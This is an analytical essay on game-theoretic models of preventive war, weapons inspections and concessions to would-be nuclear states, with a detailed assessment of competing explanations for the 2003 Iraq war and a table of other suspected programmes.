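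Suppose half of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 40 per cent are opportunists and 10 per cent are hawks. Trying to arm lowers the small power's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds half the time. An attack lowers its payoff by 0.6 if it is unarmed and by 0.1 if it is armed. With full disclosure, the small power always tries to arm. Hawks attack whether or not the attempt succeeds, and opportunists attack only if it fails, so the overall chance of an attack is 30 per cent.

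Without inspections, weapons reduce the damage from an attack by 0.5, and an attempt to get them works half the time. The attempt is therefore worth its cost of 0.1 only if the chance of an attack is at least 40 per cent, and in equilibrium the chance is exactly that. How often the small power arms depends on how much its weapons would harm the big power. With one plausible set of values, it has weapons 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under disclosure. Attacks are more frequent than under disclosure, but every kind of leader in the big power prefers this outcome, as does a small power whose leader is not crazy.

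Inspections backfire here because the big power cannot promise to spare a country that has proved it is unarmed. It comes close to making that promise by not asking for proof. The conclusion depends on the cost of arming. If arming is so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed even if the big power could see whether it had armed, the conventional case for inspections holds. If arming is so cheap that the small power will very probably try it anyway, at least some opportunists want to know whether it succeeded.

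In that last case, what the big power says beforehand can matter, even though talk doesn't directly affect either side's payoffs. Leaders with a moderate appetite for attack demand inspections, because the findings would affect their decision. Doves and hawks have already decided and want only to discourage arming, so both send conciliatory messages. The small power believes those messages only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

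Inspections can also fail when the attacker has no wish to exploit weakness, as in the game of Jelnov and colleagues. In their example, a relatively willing target would lose 0.015 by opening its facilities, perhaps through lost prestige at home. If innocent, the same target would lose 0.05 from an attack. When intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, the attacker strikes half of the innocent targets that stay closed. The willing target would therefore lose 0.025 on average by staying closed, so it opens its facilities. By their formulas, at 90 per cent accuracy the attacker strikes fewer than one in ten, and the same target stays closed. Better intelligence can thus lead to fewer inspections, which are the only conclusive evidence in the game.

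As in the basic model, the attacker may strike a target that has no bomb, even when the attacker's intelligence correctly reports none. If that intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, the attacker strikes a closed target in this situation 37.5 per cent of the time. The target wants a bomb so badly that one reassuring report does not outweigh the attacker's suspicion.

### Paying the target not to arm

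William Spaniel, then a political science doctoral student, objected on the blog *The Duck of Minerva* that any account of preventive war must also consider bargaining over the weapons programme itself. If the deterrer gives the target what it would receive once armed, the target gains nothing by arming, so it stays unarmed even if nobody can see what it is doing. The deterrer can offer slightly less, because a target that does not arm also saves the cost of the programme.

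In the notation of the basic model, with future sums converted to today's value, the target must receive at least E − k, where E is the gain from arming and k is the cost of arming. The deterrer prefers to give this amount if it is less than C, its loss from a war. The table uses E = 0.4 and C = 0.2 from the earlier example. It treats a war as ending the danger permanently and ignores small differences in timing.

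| Cost of arming (k) | Payment needed (E − k) | Loss from war (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 | The deterrer would rather fight than pay |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The deterrer is indifferent, and a deal is possible |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | The deterrer pays |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0.2 | The target has no reason to arm, so the deterrer pays nothing |

At the original cost of 0.05, the deterrer will not make concessions, and the two sides return to the game of hidden arming and occasional mistaken war. Concessions therefore limit the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe to cheap programmes that would bring the target a large gain.

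The table also implies that the target can gain from a higher cost of arming. At a cost of 0.05, the target gets no more, on average, than it would by staying unarmed without a deal. At 0.2, it gets a payment worth 0.2, while the deterrer does no worse than it would by fighting. Above 0.2, increases benefit only the deterrer. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel uses this reasoning to defend the international effort to make nuclear weapons harder to build, arguing that it often helps both sides.

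A deal of this kind has to last for many years. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, analysed it in a game with no final period. Either a credible threat of preventive war or a high enough cost of arming can deter the target. Where neither is enough, the target can win lasting concessions because it is able to arm. The deterrer keeps making them because the target could start a programme if they stopped.

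A target that expects to lose the ability to build the weapons later may decide to arm while it can, because it knows the payments will end then. Payments can also fail when the deterrer does not know how much arming would cost the target. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the cost is 0.05 and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 0.3. A payment of 0.35 would satisfy the target in either case, but that is more than the 0.2 a war would cost the deterrer. A payment of 0.1 satisfies the target only if its cost is high. That offer costs the deterrer 0.13 on average, including a loss of 0.4 if the target arms, so it is the best choice even though it leaves a one-in-ten chance of a secret programme.

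### How inspections help, and what they expose

Spaniel accepted that inspectors cannot provide perfect information, but argued that they are useful because they make arming more expensive. Inspectors effectively close the easiest places to build weapons, which are also the cheapest. A target that still wants weapons has to build them elsewhere at greater expense, so a smaller concession is enough to stop it. He used this argument to dispute the claim that imperfect information caused the Iraq war.

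Debs and Monteiro replied to Spaniel that the crucial function of inspections is to inform, because the threat of war can prevent arming if detection is good enough. They added that proof of innocence today may not secure peace, because the deterrer may still doubt that it would catch an attempt next year. They did agree that the effect on cost deserved study.

Their repeated game can accommodate both views. In one example, each period counts half as much as the one before, arming is detected with a probability of 50 per cent, and a war is effective for one period. The target then requires a concession of 0.1 of the prize per period, but the deterrer would give at most 0.067. If inspectors double the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.1, the required concession falls to 0.067 and a deal becomes just possible. Raising the detection probability to about 61 per cent instead has the same effect. Without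 any concession, peace at the original cost would require a detection probability of 87.5 per cent. Inspections that are too weak to deter arming on their own may therefore still be strong enough to support an agreement with concessions.

In the models so far, inspectors reveal only whether the target is arming. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) pointed out that inspectors who search thoroughly enough to reassure the deterrer may also have to enter military bases and record where the target keeps its existing weapons, and the deterrer could use that information in an attack. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, cites their work for the claim that this risk gave Saddam Hussein a reason to keep inspectors out.

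In the two-period example, an unarmed target, which could win 30 per cent of the prize by fighting, receives 0.54 over the two periods. If the inspectors' findings reduced what it could win to 20 per cent, the deterrer would offer it only that much. The target's total would then fall to 0.36, so it would lose a third of its income by proving that it was unarmed. The deterrer could promise not to use what the inspectors had learned, but it would later have reason to break that promise too.

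An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough about new weapons without revealing too much about existing defences. Whether such a level exists depends largely on the technology. Inspectors may be able to monitor a large reactor far from any base without seeing much else, but they can't inspect a workshop inside a missile base without also inspecting the base.

### Waiting for a programme to mature

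In the two-period game, the deterrer has one chance to attack. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), the programme advances over time, and the deterrer sees the target's efforts and progress imperfectly. If the two sides have no agreement, the deterrer watches the programme and attacks only when completion seems near. Whether there is a war then depends partly on luck, because neither side controls exactly when the programme advances or when the deterrer learns of it. The target may surprise the deterrer with finished weapons, or the deterrer may attack a programme that was not close to success. Bas and Coe prove that there is no war once the weapons exist, and the deterrer has to offer better terms instead.

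A simplified calculation shows why waiting can be sensible. Suppose the deterrer knows of a programme, E is 0.4 and C is 0.2 as before, and a cost counts for 5 per cent less if it falls a year later. Postponing the war for a year then saves 5 per cent of 0.2, or 0.01. If the programme finishes during that year, the deterrer will be about 0.2 worse off than if it had attacked. It should therefore wait as long as the chance of completion within the year is below about 5 per cent. Doubt about whether the programme exists is a further reason to wait.

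In this theory, a government's estimate of a rival's progress matters as much as the evidence that a programme exists. A government may be certain that a rival has begun and still hold back for years, or may attack on slight evidence that the programme has reached its last stage. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises the article, adds that better intelligence, sabotage and a stronger ability to attack can each backfire, discouraging one potential builder but encouraging another. This could happen, for example, if a deterrer that expects plenty of warning waits to act, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for the target.

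### Limited attacks

Governments often respond to a rival's investment with something between war and acceptance. In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and then destroyed a Syrian reactor with an air strike. Schram calls such limited operations "hassling" when their purpose is to slow a rival's rise in power. They count as preventive war under the broad definition, but he treats them as a separate option because they involve much smaller losses than a full war and usually reduce the investment without ending it.

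In Schram's model, the target's arming is visible, but the deterrer's ability to carry out limited attacks is partly secret, so the target chooses how much to invest without knowing what level will provoke a strike or a war. In 2007, for example, Syria probably did not know that Israel had a cyberweapon that could disable Syrian air defences. The main result is that becoming better at limited attacks can leave a deterrer worse off.

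This can happen because the target becomes bolder. Suppose a small programme is worth 0.1 to the target and provokes no response. A large programme is worth 0.3 if the deterrer tolerates it and 0.15 if a limited strike damages it, but the target loses 0.2 in a war. If the deterrer cannot make a limited strike and the target puts the chance of war at 60 per cent, the large programme is worth 0 on average, so the target settles for the small one. If the deterrer then acquires precise weapons, the target may expect a limited strike 50 per cent of the time and war only 10 per cent of the time. The large programme is now worth 0.175 on average, so the target goes ahead. The deterrer has gained a response short of war but faces large programmes more often.

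A deterrer can also lose by becoming more predictable. While the target is unsure how the deterrer would respond, a deterrer that would never start a war can benefit from the target's fear that it might. Public improvements in the deterrer's precision weapons can make a limited strike the obvious response, and the target can then choose the largest programme that would still be worth having after such a strike. Schram proves that, in a broad class of models, better tools for limited attack can leave their owner worse off only through emboldening or predictability. He concludes that a state might rationally refuse a free improvement in those tools.

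Schram uses the case of Iraq to connect emboldening to inspections. The United States bombed Iraq for four days in 1998 after Iraq had turned inspectors away. A government that expects a few days of bombing for refusing inspectors may find the risk acceptable. Limited attacks can thus lead to more concealment, although the formal model does not include concealment.

### Uncertainty that favours peace

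Most models of preventive war assume that both sides know how much power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption, so states must estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Fear of a future shift can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict.

Powell's example with a yearly prize of $100 illustrates the effect. The declining side could get $40 a year by attacking now, or $36 a year by waiting until its rival's chance of victory rose from 50 to 80 per cent, so it attacked. Suppose instead that the rise has only a 50 per cent chance of happening. If it does not happen, the declining side can keep $60 a year, because its rival will accept the $40 it could get by fighting. Waiting is now worth $48 a year on average, which is more than the $40 from attacking. A rival's sudden gain is likewise less alarming if it may be temporary. *Peaceful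 Uncertainty* reports support for the model in data on power shifts and wars between states.

This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, because the effect of uncertainty depends on what a side would otherwise have known. If it would have been sure of a large shift in power, uncertainty about the shift's size makes war less attractive. But war becomes more attractive to a side that would have known it was safe and instead can't tell whether its rival has secretly armed.

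### What depends on the assumptions

In most of these models, one side makes a strategic choice that the other cannot observe, at least for a time. The exceptions are Schram's, in which the deterrer hides part of its capability, and the one in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, in which states can only estimate future power. Not knowing the other side's choice is dangerous mainly because some promise would not be credible. The target cannot commit to staying unarmed. A big power may be unable to commit to sparing an unarmed country, to making concessions after the threat has gone, or to not using what it learned from inspectors. Solving one of these problems can expose another. For example, when an honest inspection proves that a country is not arming, an opportunist learns that it is safe to attack.

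The effects of particular policies depend more on the model. Sanctions and export controls make arming more expensive. In Debs and Monteiro's game this reduces the risk of war, and in Spaniel's it can make a peaceful deal possible, but in the game of Meirowitz and colleagues it increases the risk until arming becomes so expensive that it stops altogether. A government considering sanctions would therefore need to know whether it faces an unfinished programme that it could still destroy or finished weapons that it cannot count.

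Better information helps most when it arrives before the weapons are ready and the side receiving it does not want to attack an unarmed rival. Even then, detection is not all that matters. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of its actions. These correspond closely to hidden type and hidden action. The paper also considers misunderstanding, in which a side does not know what its rival has observed or how much its rival trusts it.

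Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example is a repeated security dilemma, in which two states that would both prefer peace may act aggressively out of fear of each other. If one state mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, it retaliates, and the other, unaware of the mistake, sees the retaliation as unprovoked. The resulting conflict can last long or become permanent. They show that conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of any single misperception approaches zero. They did not design this model for preventive war, but it is relevant to Debs and Monteiro's finding that good enough detection secures peace, because that finding assumes that each side knows how good the deterrer's detection is.

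## The case of Iraq in 2003

Historians have unusually good evidence for testing Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the Iraq war, because the invading forces captured the Iraqi government's files and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. These records let historians compare what US officials suspected with what Iraq was doing.

### From the Gulf War to the invasion

Iraq had once run a secret nuclear weapons programme, and its enemies largely missed it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses the captured recordings, reports that Israeli intelligence first heard about Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment in 1989. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. The United States discovered how far the programme had come only after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait early in 1991.

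The UN Security Council set out Iraq's disarmament terms in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. Iraq could not have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM, a new UN commission, would check the chemical, biological and missile terms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the nuclear ones. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had complied, and a breach could end the ceasefire.

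Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted, but his government declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* describes the inspectors' task as impossible from then on, because they had to establish exactly what Iraq had once possessed.

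In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials assumed that he would reveal everything, so they boxed up the remaining documents, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA judged in a 2004 review that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, Western analysts concluded from the documents that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught.

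UNSCOM then asked for access to more military sites and to Saddam's palaces, while American officials said openly that they wanted a different government in Iraq. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

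After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration began to threaten Iraq with war. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, and they returned in November under a new resolution, 1441. Iraq's declaration to the UN in December mostly repeated old information.

Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspectorate, gave mixed reports. On 27 January 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq was granting access to sites but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March he described faster cooperation and said the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the same meeting that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. By then Iraq had started destroying its Al Samud II missiles, which the UN had prohibited in February. It had not finished when the inspectors withdrew, and the invasion began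 on 20 March.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer in *Finding the Truth*. Its key findings begin with a chapter on *Regime Strategic Intent* and treat stocks, programmes and intentions separately.

The group found no significant weapons stocks. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found only a few old, abandoned munitions. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group could not account for the remains of up to 25 biological bombs, but any that survived would probably contain only degraded material.

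The group also found no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq's ability to restart nuclear work had declined steadily since 1991, and the country had abandoned its biological programme by the end of 1995. Its chemical industry could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, but there was no credible sign that Iraq had tried to do this. Missiles were the main exception. Iraq had designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, well beyond the limit, although none had reached production.

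The evidence on Saddam's intentions is weaker than the evidence on his weapons stocks. The Iraq Survey Group attributed his wish to rearm after sanctions mainly to the threat from Iran, but it found no written plan or team of planners. His subordinates inferred his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks, and they faced possible prosecution when they spoke to interrogators. The Independent reported that one former science adviser expected Saddam to revive every programme after sanctions, but had never heard him say so explicitly.

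The day after the report came out, the White House's *Global Message* (2004) presented it as showing that Saddam had kept both the intent and the capability for weapons of mass destruction. This is partly fair for chemical weapons but misleading for nuclear weapons, which would have changed the balance of power most.

### Matching the model to the record

In Debs and Monteiro's account, the United States invaded mainly to prevent a nuclear weapons programme that it could neither observe nor rule out.

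The feared gain from arming (E in the model) was large because a nuclear bomb would have protected Saddam from any foreign attempt to overthrow him. It seemed even larger after September 2001, when officials worried that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. Chemical and biological weapons would have mattered much less because, as Coe (2012) points out in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, American forces could defeat Iraq even if it used them.

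Officials expected the cost of war, C, to be small because the coalition had won so easily in 1991. Debs and Monteiro put it "orders of magnitude" below the cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam, let alone deposing him.

The detection probability, p, is the chance that American intelligence would notice hidden Iraqi investment in time. Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of September 2001 undermined the administration's trust in its intelligence agencies. The administration also had older reasons for doubt. The agencies had missed the extent of Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, and from the end of 1998 they had no inspectors in Iraq to help them.

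The Survey Group's findings bear on the last quantity, k, the cost to Iraq of arming. Saddam's main goal was to escape sanctions, and the discovery of a new programme could have ruined years of effort. The group judged that he was close to success by the end of 1999. This risk made k high, but it would disappear once sanctions ended. That fits the repeated version of the model, in which a target that is innocent today may arm later.

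The timing of the war is harder to explain. If detection was already too weak to deter Iraq, a further loss of trust should have made little difference. In the numerical example, lowering p from 50 per cent to zero raises the probability of war only from 83 to 87.5 per cent. The attacks of September 2001 could have had a large effect by pushing p below the threshold for peace or by pushing E above C. The agencies had missed so much before 1991 that p had probably been below the threshold for years, which leaves a rise in E as the explanation. But no one measured E independently of the decision to invade, and Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would shift power so much.

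In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a reply to critics, Debs and Monteiro (2013) say that their theory identifies reasons why war became more likely after 2001, and more likely against Iraq than against suspects that could retaliate more strongly. They say it does not "retro-predict" the invasion.

### The one per cent doctrine

Debs and Monteiro call the invasion a textbook application of the "one percent doctrine", which commentators attribute to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain.

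The model justifies acting on such slight suspicion only under extreme conditions. After an unclear signal, an attack is worthwhile once the chance that the target is arming reaches C/E, which was 50 per cent in the earlier example. That threshold falls to 1 per cent if an Iraqi bomb would do a hundred times as much damage to American interests as a war, which is roughly what "orders of magnitude" implies. If the war cost $100 billion, E would have to be $10 trillion, about as much as the American economy produced in a year.

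Almost every war would then be a mistake. Suppose that p is 50 per cent and that arming costs the target an eighth of what it would gain, as in the example. When E is a hundred times C, the target arms only about 2 per cent of the time, and about 98 per cent of wars are against a target that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro accept the direction of this result, writing that the conditions that made war attractive in 2003 also made it more likely to be a mistake.

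In the model's equilibrium, a government that feared a loss 100 times the cost of war would see only about a 1 per cent chance that the target was arming after an unclear signal. It would understand that its readiness to attack had deterred the target from doing so. American officials thought it far more likely that Iraq was arming. Either the loss they feared was smaller relative to the cost of war, or they were not reasoning about Iraq's incentives as the model assumes.

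Coe has more practical doubts. There was little reason to think that Saddam would risk giving a weapon to terrorists. American intelligence agencies considered it unlikely, except perhaps if his survival was in danger, as it would be in an invasion. The doctrine also does not explain why the United States needed a war to remove the risk when it had contained Iraq for a decade.

### Were American officials uncertain?

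David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, had already examined the war through bargaining theory and found the theory inadequate. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argued that both governments had created their own information failures by forming self-deluding beliefs, and that scholars needed a new behavioural theory of war. He did not reject bargaining theory altogether, and in *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) still describe war as a failure of bargaining.

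Lake's most damaging objection to the hidden-arming account is that officials were certain Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro quote him as saying that "certainly everyone in the administration" was absolutely convinced of this. If so, they behaved like people with full information, except that their information was wrong. We then need to explain why they believed it so firmly, and a model in which clear evidence is always true cannot do that.

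Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming and doubted that they would catch a later attempt in time. Support for the war also extended far beyond the administration, so one group's delusions cannot explain all of it. Debs and Monteiro do grant that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no weapons.

They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure and concluded that, on what Western governments knew, a responsible analyst could not have judged that Iraq's programmes had ceased. This helps their case because it means that careful analysts would also have been suspicious. But it doesn't mean that those analysts would have been sure the programmes were active, so Jervis's judgement does not justify the confidence that officials expressed in public.

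False alarms about Iraq give Lake's objection some support. Before the war, analysts had linked eleven large depots to the movement or storage of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found plausible innocent explanations for what the analysts had seen, and it established that there had been no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with the strongest apparent link. Coe notes that human sources also wrongly told American intelligence throughout the 1990s that the nuclear programme was continuing. The model of Debs and Monteiro excludes such false evidence of arming, while that of Jelnov and colleagues allows it. In 2002, American agencies estimated that Iraq was five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. Such an estimate presupposes a programme and leaves doubt mainly about its speed.

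### Why Iraq did not clear its name

Another of Lake's objections concerns Saddam's behaviour. A leader who had no weapons and faced invasion should have done everything he could to prove he had none. Lake argues that Saddam instead kept the facts obscure because he was also addressing Iran and his potential enemies at home, who might have attacked him if they had known how weak he was. A two-player model leaves out these other audiences. The Survey Group's report partly supports Lake. PBS (2004) summarised it as finding that Saddam wanted the world to believe he had more weapons capability than he did.

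Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam had addressed the same audiences for more than ten years without provoking an invasion, and that Iraq would have struggled to prove it was not arming even without them. They conclude that these other audiences were not necessary for the war and so did not cause it. The first point is weak, because Iraq's inability to promise that it would not arm was just as old, and by the same reasoning it would not be a cause either.

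The captured recordings are a better test, and they do not support Lake's explanation. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in them that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran or a revolt. Iraqi officials mainly feared that each new admission would lead to more punishment and embarrass France and Russia, which wanted to ease the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons without getting even a piece of bread in return. In May 1995, before he defected, Kamil advised Saddam to account for seventeen tons of biological agent without admitting that Iraq had ever loaded any into warheads.

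*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the same trap. Revealing more made it less likely that sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a Braut-Hegghammer seminar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Inspectors could easily mistake the officials' fear for a sign of the government's guilt.

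Debs and Monteiro blame Iraq's inability to promise credibly that it would stay unarmed, while *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the inability of the United States to promise credibly that it would stop punishing Iraq if Iraq complied. By 1998, when Congress made it official American policy to remove Saddam's government, he had good reason to think that honesty would gain him nothing. However, these recorded meetings took place in the 1990s, so they are weaker evidence of what he was thinking in early 2003, when the penalty for failing to convince Washington was invasion rather than sanctions.

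### The cost that officials left out

The occupation of Iraq was long and bloody, and Lake argues that the administration never seriously considered the cost of governing the country after Saddam's fall. This is a large omission, because the case for preventive war depends on its cost. Lake also criticises bargaining theory for ignoring both these costs and the domestic interest groups that wanted the war.

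Debs and Monteiro hold that the administration had misperceptions, but that the war could have happened without them. Their model depends on what leaders expected a war to cost, and these leaders expected the cost to be low. The model explains why leaders with this mistaken expectation chose war, but not why they held it when higher estimates were available. Coe reports that the economist William Nordhaus estimated in late 2002 that the war could cost between $100 billion and $2 trillion. At the higher figure, acting on a 1 per cent suspicion would make sense only if an Iraqi bomb threatened a loss of at least $200 trillion.

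Debs and Monteiro oppose bombing Iran's nuclear sites because the cost would be too high. Washington Monthly asked how a few air strikes could be too costly if occupying Iraq for almost a decade was not. Part of the answer is that an invasion can prevent arming for much longer than an air strike can. The United States also could not have bombed an Iraqi programme it could not locate. But the magazine adds that the United States planned from the outset to occupy and democratise Iraq, and preventing a bomb would not have required building a democracy.

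Many scholars think the war had larger aims. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the literature into a security school, which emphasises fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal democracy. Debs and Monteiro's model belongs to the security school. If the hegemony school is right, the United States expected to benefit from invading whether or not Iraq was arming, and even perfect evidence that it was not might have failed to protect Saddam.

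### The last weeks before the war

By the middle of February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait. Spaniel accepts that the hidden-arming account fits events up to that point. Iraq had frustrated inspectors for years and tolerated occasional American air strikes to keep Iran guessing. The troops showed Saddam that this time the threat was real, and he changed course. In his memoir, Blix recalled that the Iraqis became "almost frantic" in trying to supply documents and find people for his team to interview, and that they did not deny access to sites. Spaniel argues that if uncertainty had been the problem, the United States would have used this opening to negotiate. The administration ignored it, so he concludes that imperfect information cannot have caused the war.

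In their response, Debs and Monteiro give little weight to a memoir written after the event, and note that Blix's reports to the UN remained ambiguous until the war began. Their stronger argument, about detecting a later programme, has some merit because the Iraqis were cooperating under the threat of an army that could not stay in Kuwait indefinitely.

However, it does not explain the hurry. In Bas and Coe's theory, a deterrer can wait while a rival's programme is far from completion. American agencies thought that Iraq needed at least five more years, and inspectors were now inside the country for the first time since 1998. Iraq was very unlikely to finish a bomb in the few months that Blix had asked for. If there was a reason not to wait, it must have been something else, such as the difficulty of keeping the troops in place or holding the coalition together.

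### When keeping the peace costs too much

Coe bases his explanation of the war on costs of this kind. After 1991 the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones, forces stationed nearby and occasional air strikes. Coe argues that the United States went to war in 2003 because containment had become more expensive than war.

In his model, the United States decides in each period whether to pay for containment. Containment makes a secret nuclear programme less likely to succeed and more likely to be discovered, and makes any later war easier to win. Without it, Iraq would pursue a bomb whatever deal it had signed. Under these assumptions, war follows if and only if continued containment would cost the two countries more in total than a war would. The United States would have the same reason to fight even if it were confident that Iraq had no programme at the time.

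Coe describes how the cost of maintaining sanctions rose. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and much of the world blamed the United States. Rising oil prices after 1999 made the loss of Iraqi oil more painful. Iraq used its trade to win over Russia, France, China and its own neighbours, and the Survey Group later calculated that Iraq had earned more than $11 billion outside UN controls. The Bush administration twice failed to get the Security Council to adopt tighter and more selective sanctions that would have stopped the smuggling. Meanwhile, the expected cost of war fell as American forces improved and the Iraqi army decayed.

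It is much less clear whether containment had come to cost more than war. Coe cites a study by Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel that used only information available before the invasion. It estimated the cost at $300 billion to $700 billion for containment and $100 billion to $870 billion for war. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the range for containment is equivalent to $15 billion to $35 billion a year indefinitely. A reasonable official could have judged either option more expensive. Neither range includes diplomatic or political costs, which are important in Coe's argument but have never been measured.

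Coe thinks many officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations already considered containment a losing policy by 1999, when hopes for a coup in Baghdad had also faded. In this account, they lacked public support for an unprovoked war until the attacks of September 2001 created it. Stieb (2019), in *The Regime Change Consensus*, similarly traces the invasion to the containment policy of the 1990s and American political debates about it.

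Coe's account explains two facts that are hard to explain on Debs and Monteiro's account. In the early 1990s inspectors caught Iraq hiding parts of its nuclear programme, and there was broad international support for using force, yet the United States did not invade. In 2003 the administration showed little interest in encouraging reports from the inspectors. Both make sense if the decision depended on the burden of containment rather than the latest evidence about weapons. Coe adds that inspectors can look for weapons and factories, unlike a government's resolve, so Iraq could have removed most of the uncertainty by giving them access to every site. Inspectors could not examine weapons that Iraq had destroyed without records, so this argument is too optimistic about the past. It is more convincing about a working nuclear programme, which needs large facilities.

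The Survey Group's findings only partly support Coe. They confirm that sanctions were eroding and that Saddam probably hoped to rearm once they ended. But they also show that Iraq's nuclear expertise had decayed much further than Washington realised. Had American officials known this, they might have settled for a looser and cheaper form of containment, so some of the cost of containment came from uncertainty. Coe's model also depends, more basically, on Iraq being able to arm in secret. If the United States could have observed Iraq perfectly and at no cost, it could have deterred a nuclear programme by threat alone, and would have needed neither containment nor war.

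### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The explanations differ most clearly about what would have happened if Iraq had somehow proved in March 2003 that it was disarmed.

| Explanation | Effect of proof that Iraq was disarmed | Documents that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arming (Debs and Monteiro) | Peace, if officials also trusted themselves to catch a later attempt | Discussions of how likely the United States was to miss a programme, with and without permanent inspectors |
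| Self-delusion (Lake) | Officials would have dismissed the proof | Warnings about weak evidence or high costs that reached decision-makers and did not affect them |
| Costly containment (Coe) | War, unless containment also became cheaper | Comparisons between the cost of containing Iraq for many more years and the cost of invading |
| American hegemony | War | Plans whose aims did not depend on whether Iraq had weapons |

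The hidden-arming account is the hardest of these to refute. Finding a weapons programme would have justified war, and when inspectors found nothing, Debs and Monteiro could still point to the danger that Iraq would arm later. A fairer test is whether officials seriously considered a permanent inspection system, and what chance of detection they would have accepted. If they never considered these questions, it is difficult to argue that doubts about detection drove their decision.

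Recordings of Saddam's meetings in the winter of 2002–03 would help explain Iraq's decisions. If he said that he could avoid an invasion by cooperating but held back because of Iran, that would support Lake's account. If he thought the Americans would invade whatever he did, the problem was closer to the one in the earlier recordings, in which he saw no reward for compliance.

The date Bush decided to invade also matters, because the model assumes that the evidence comes before the decision. If he had already decided when the inspectors returned in November 2002, nothing they found could have influenced him, and any uncertainty that led to the war must have been the uncertainty of the previous four years, when there were no inspectors in Iraq.

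## Other suspected programmes, statistics and laboratory games

In the winter of 2002–03, while the United States prepared to invade Iraq over a suspected weapons programme it could not find, North Korea openly revived its nuclear weapons programme. It expelled international inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then restarted a reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs. The Bush administration had far better evidence that North Korea was arming than that Iraq was, but it did not attack North Korea.

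A single war cannot show how much doubt about hidden investment matters, because too many other things could explain one decision. The table compares other suspected programmes by what outsiders could see, the likely losses from an attack, and whether an attack took place.

| Target | What outsiders could see | Expected cost of an attack | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, before 1949 | A programme, but not its pace | War with a great power | No |
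| China, early 1960s | Progress towards a first bomb | High | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor under international inspection | Low | Yes, by Israel |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | An enrichment plant | Possible war, and condemnation | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | Nuclear plants with irregular records | Very high | No |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | A restarted reactor, and signs of secret enrichment | Very high | No |
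| Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor, found before it operated | Low | Yes, by Israel |
| Iran, 2025 | Large-scale enrichment, but not any work on a weapon itself | Lower than in earlier years | Yes, by Israel and the United States |

### When an attack costs too much

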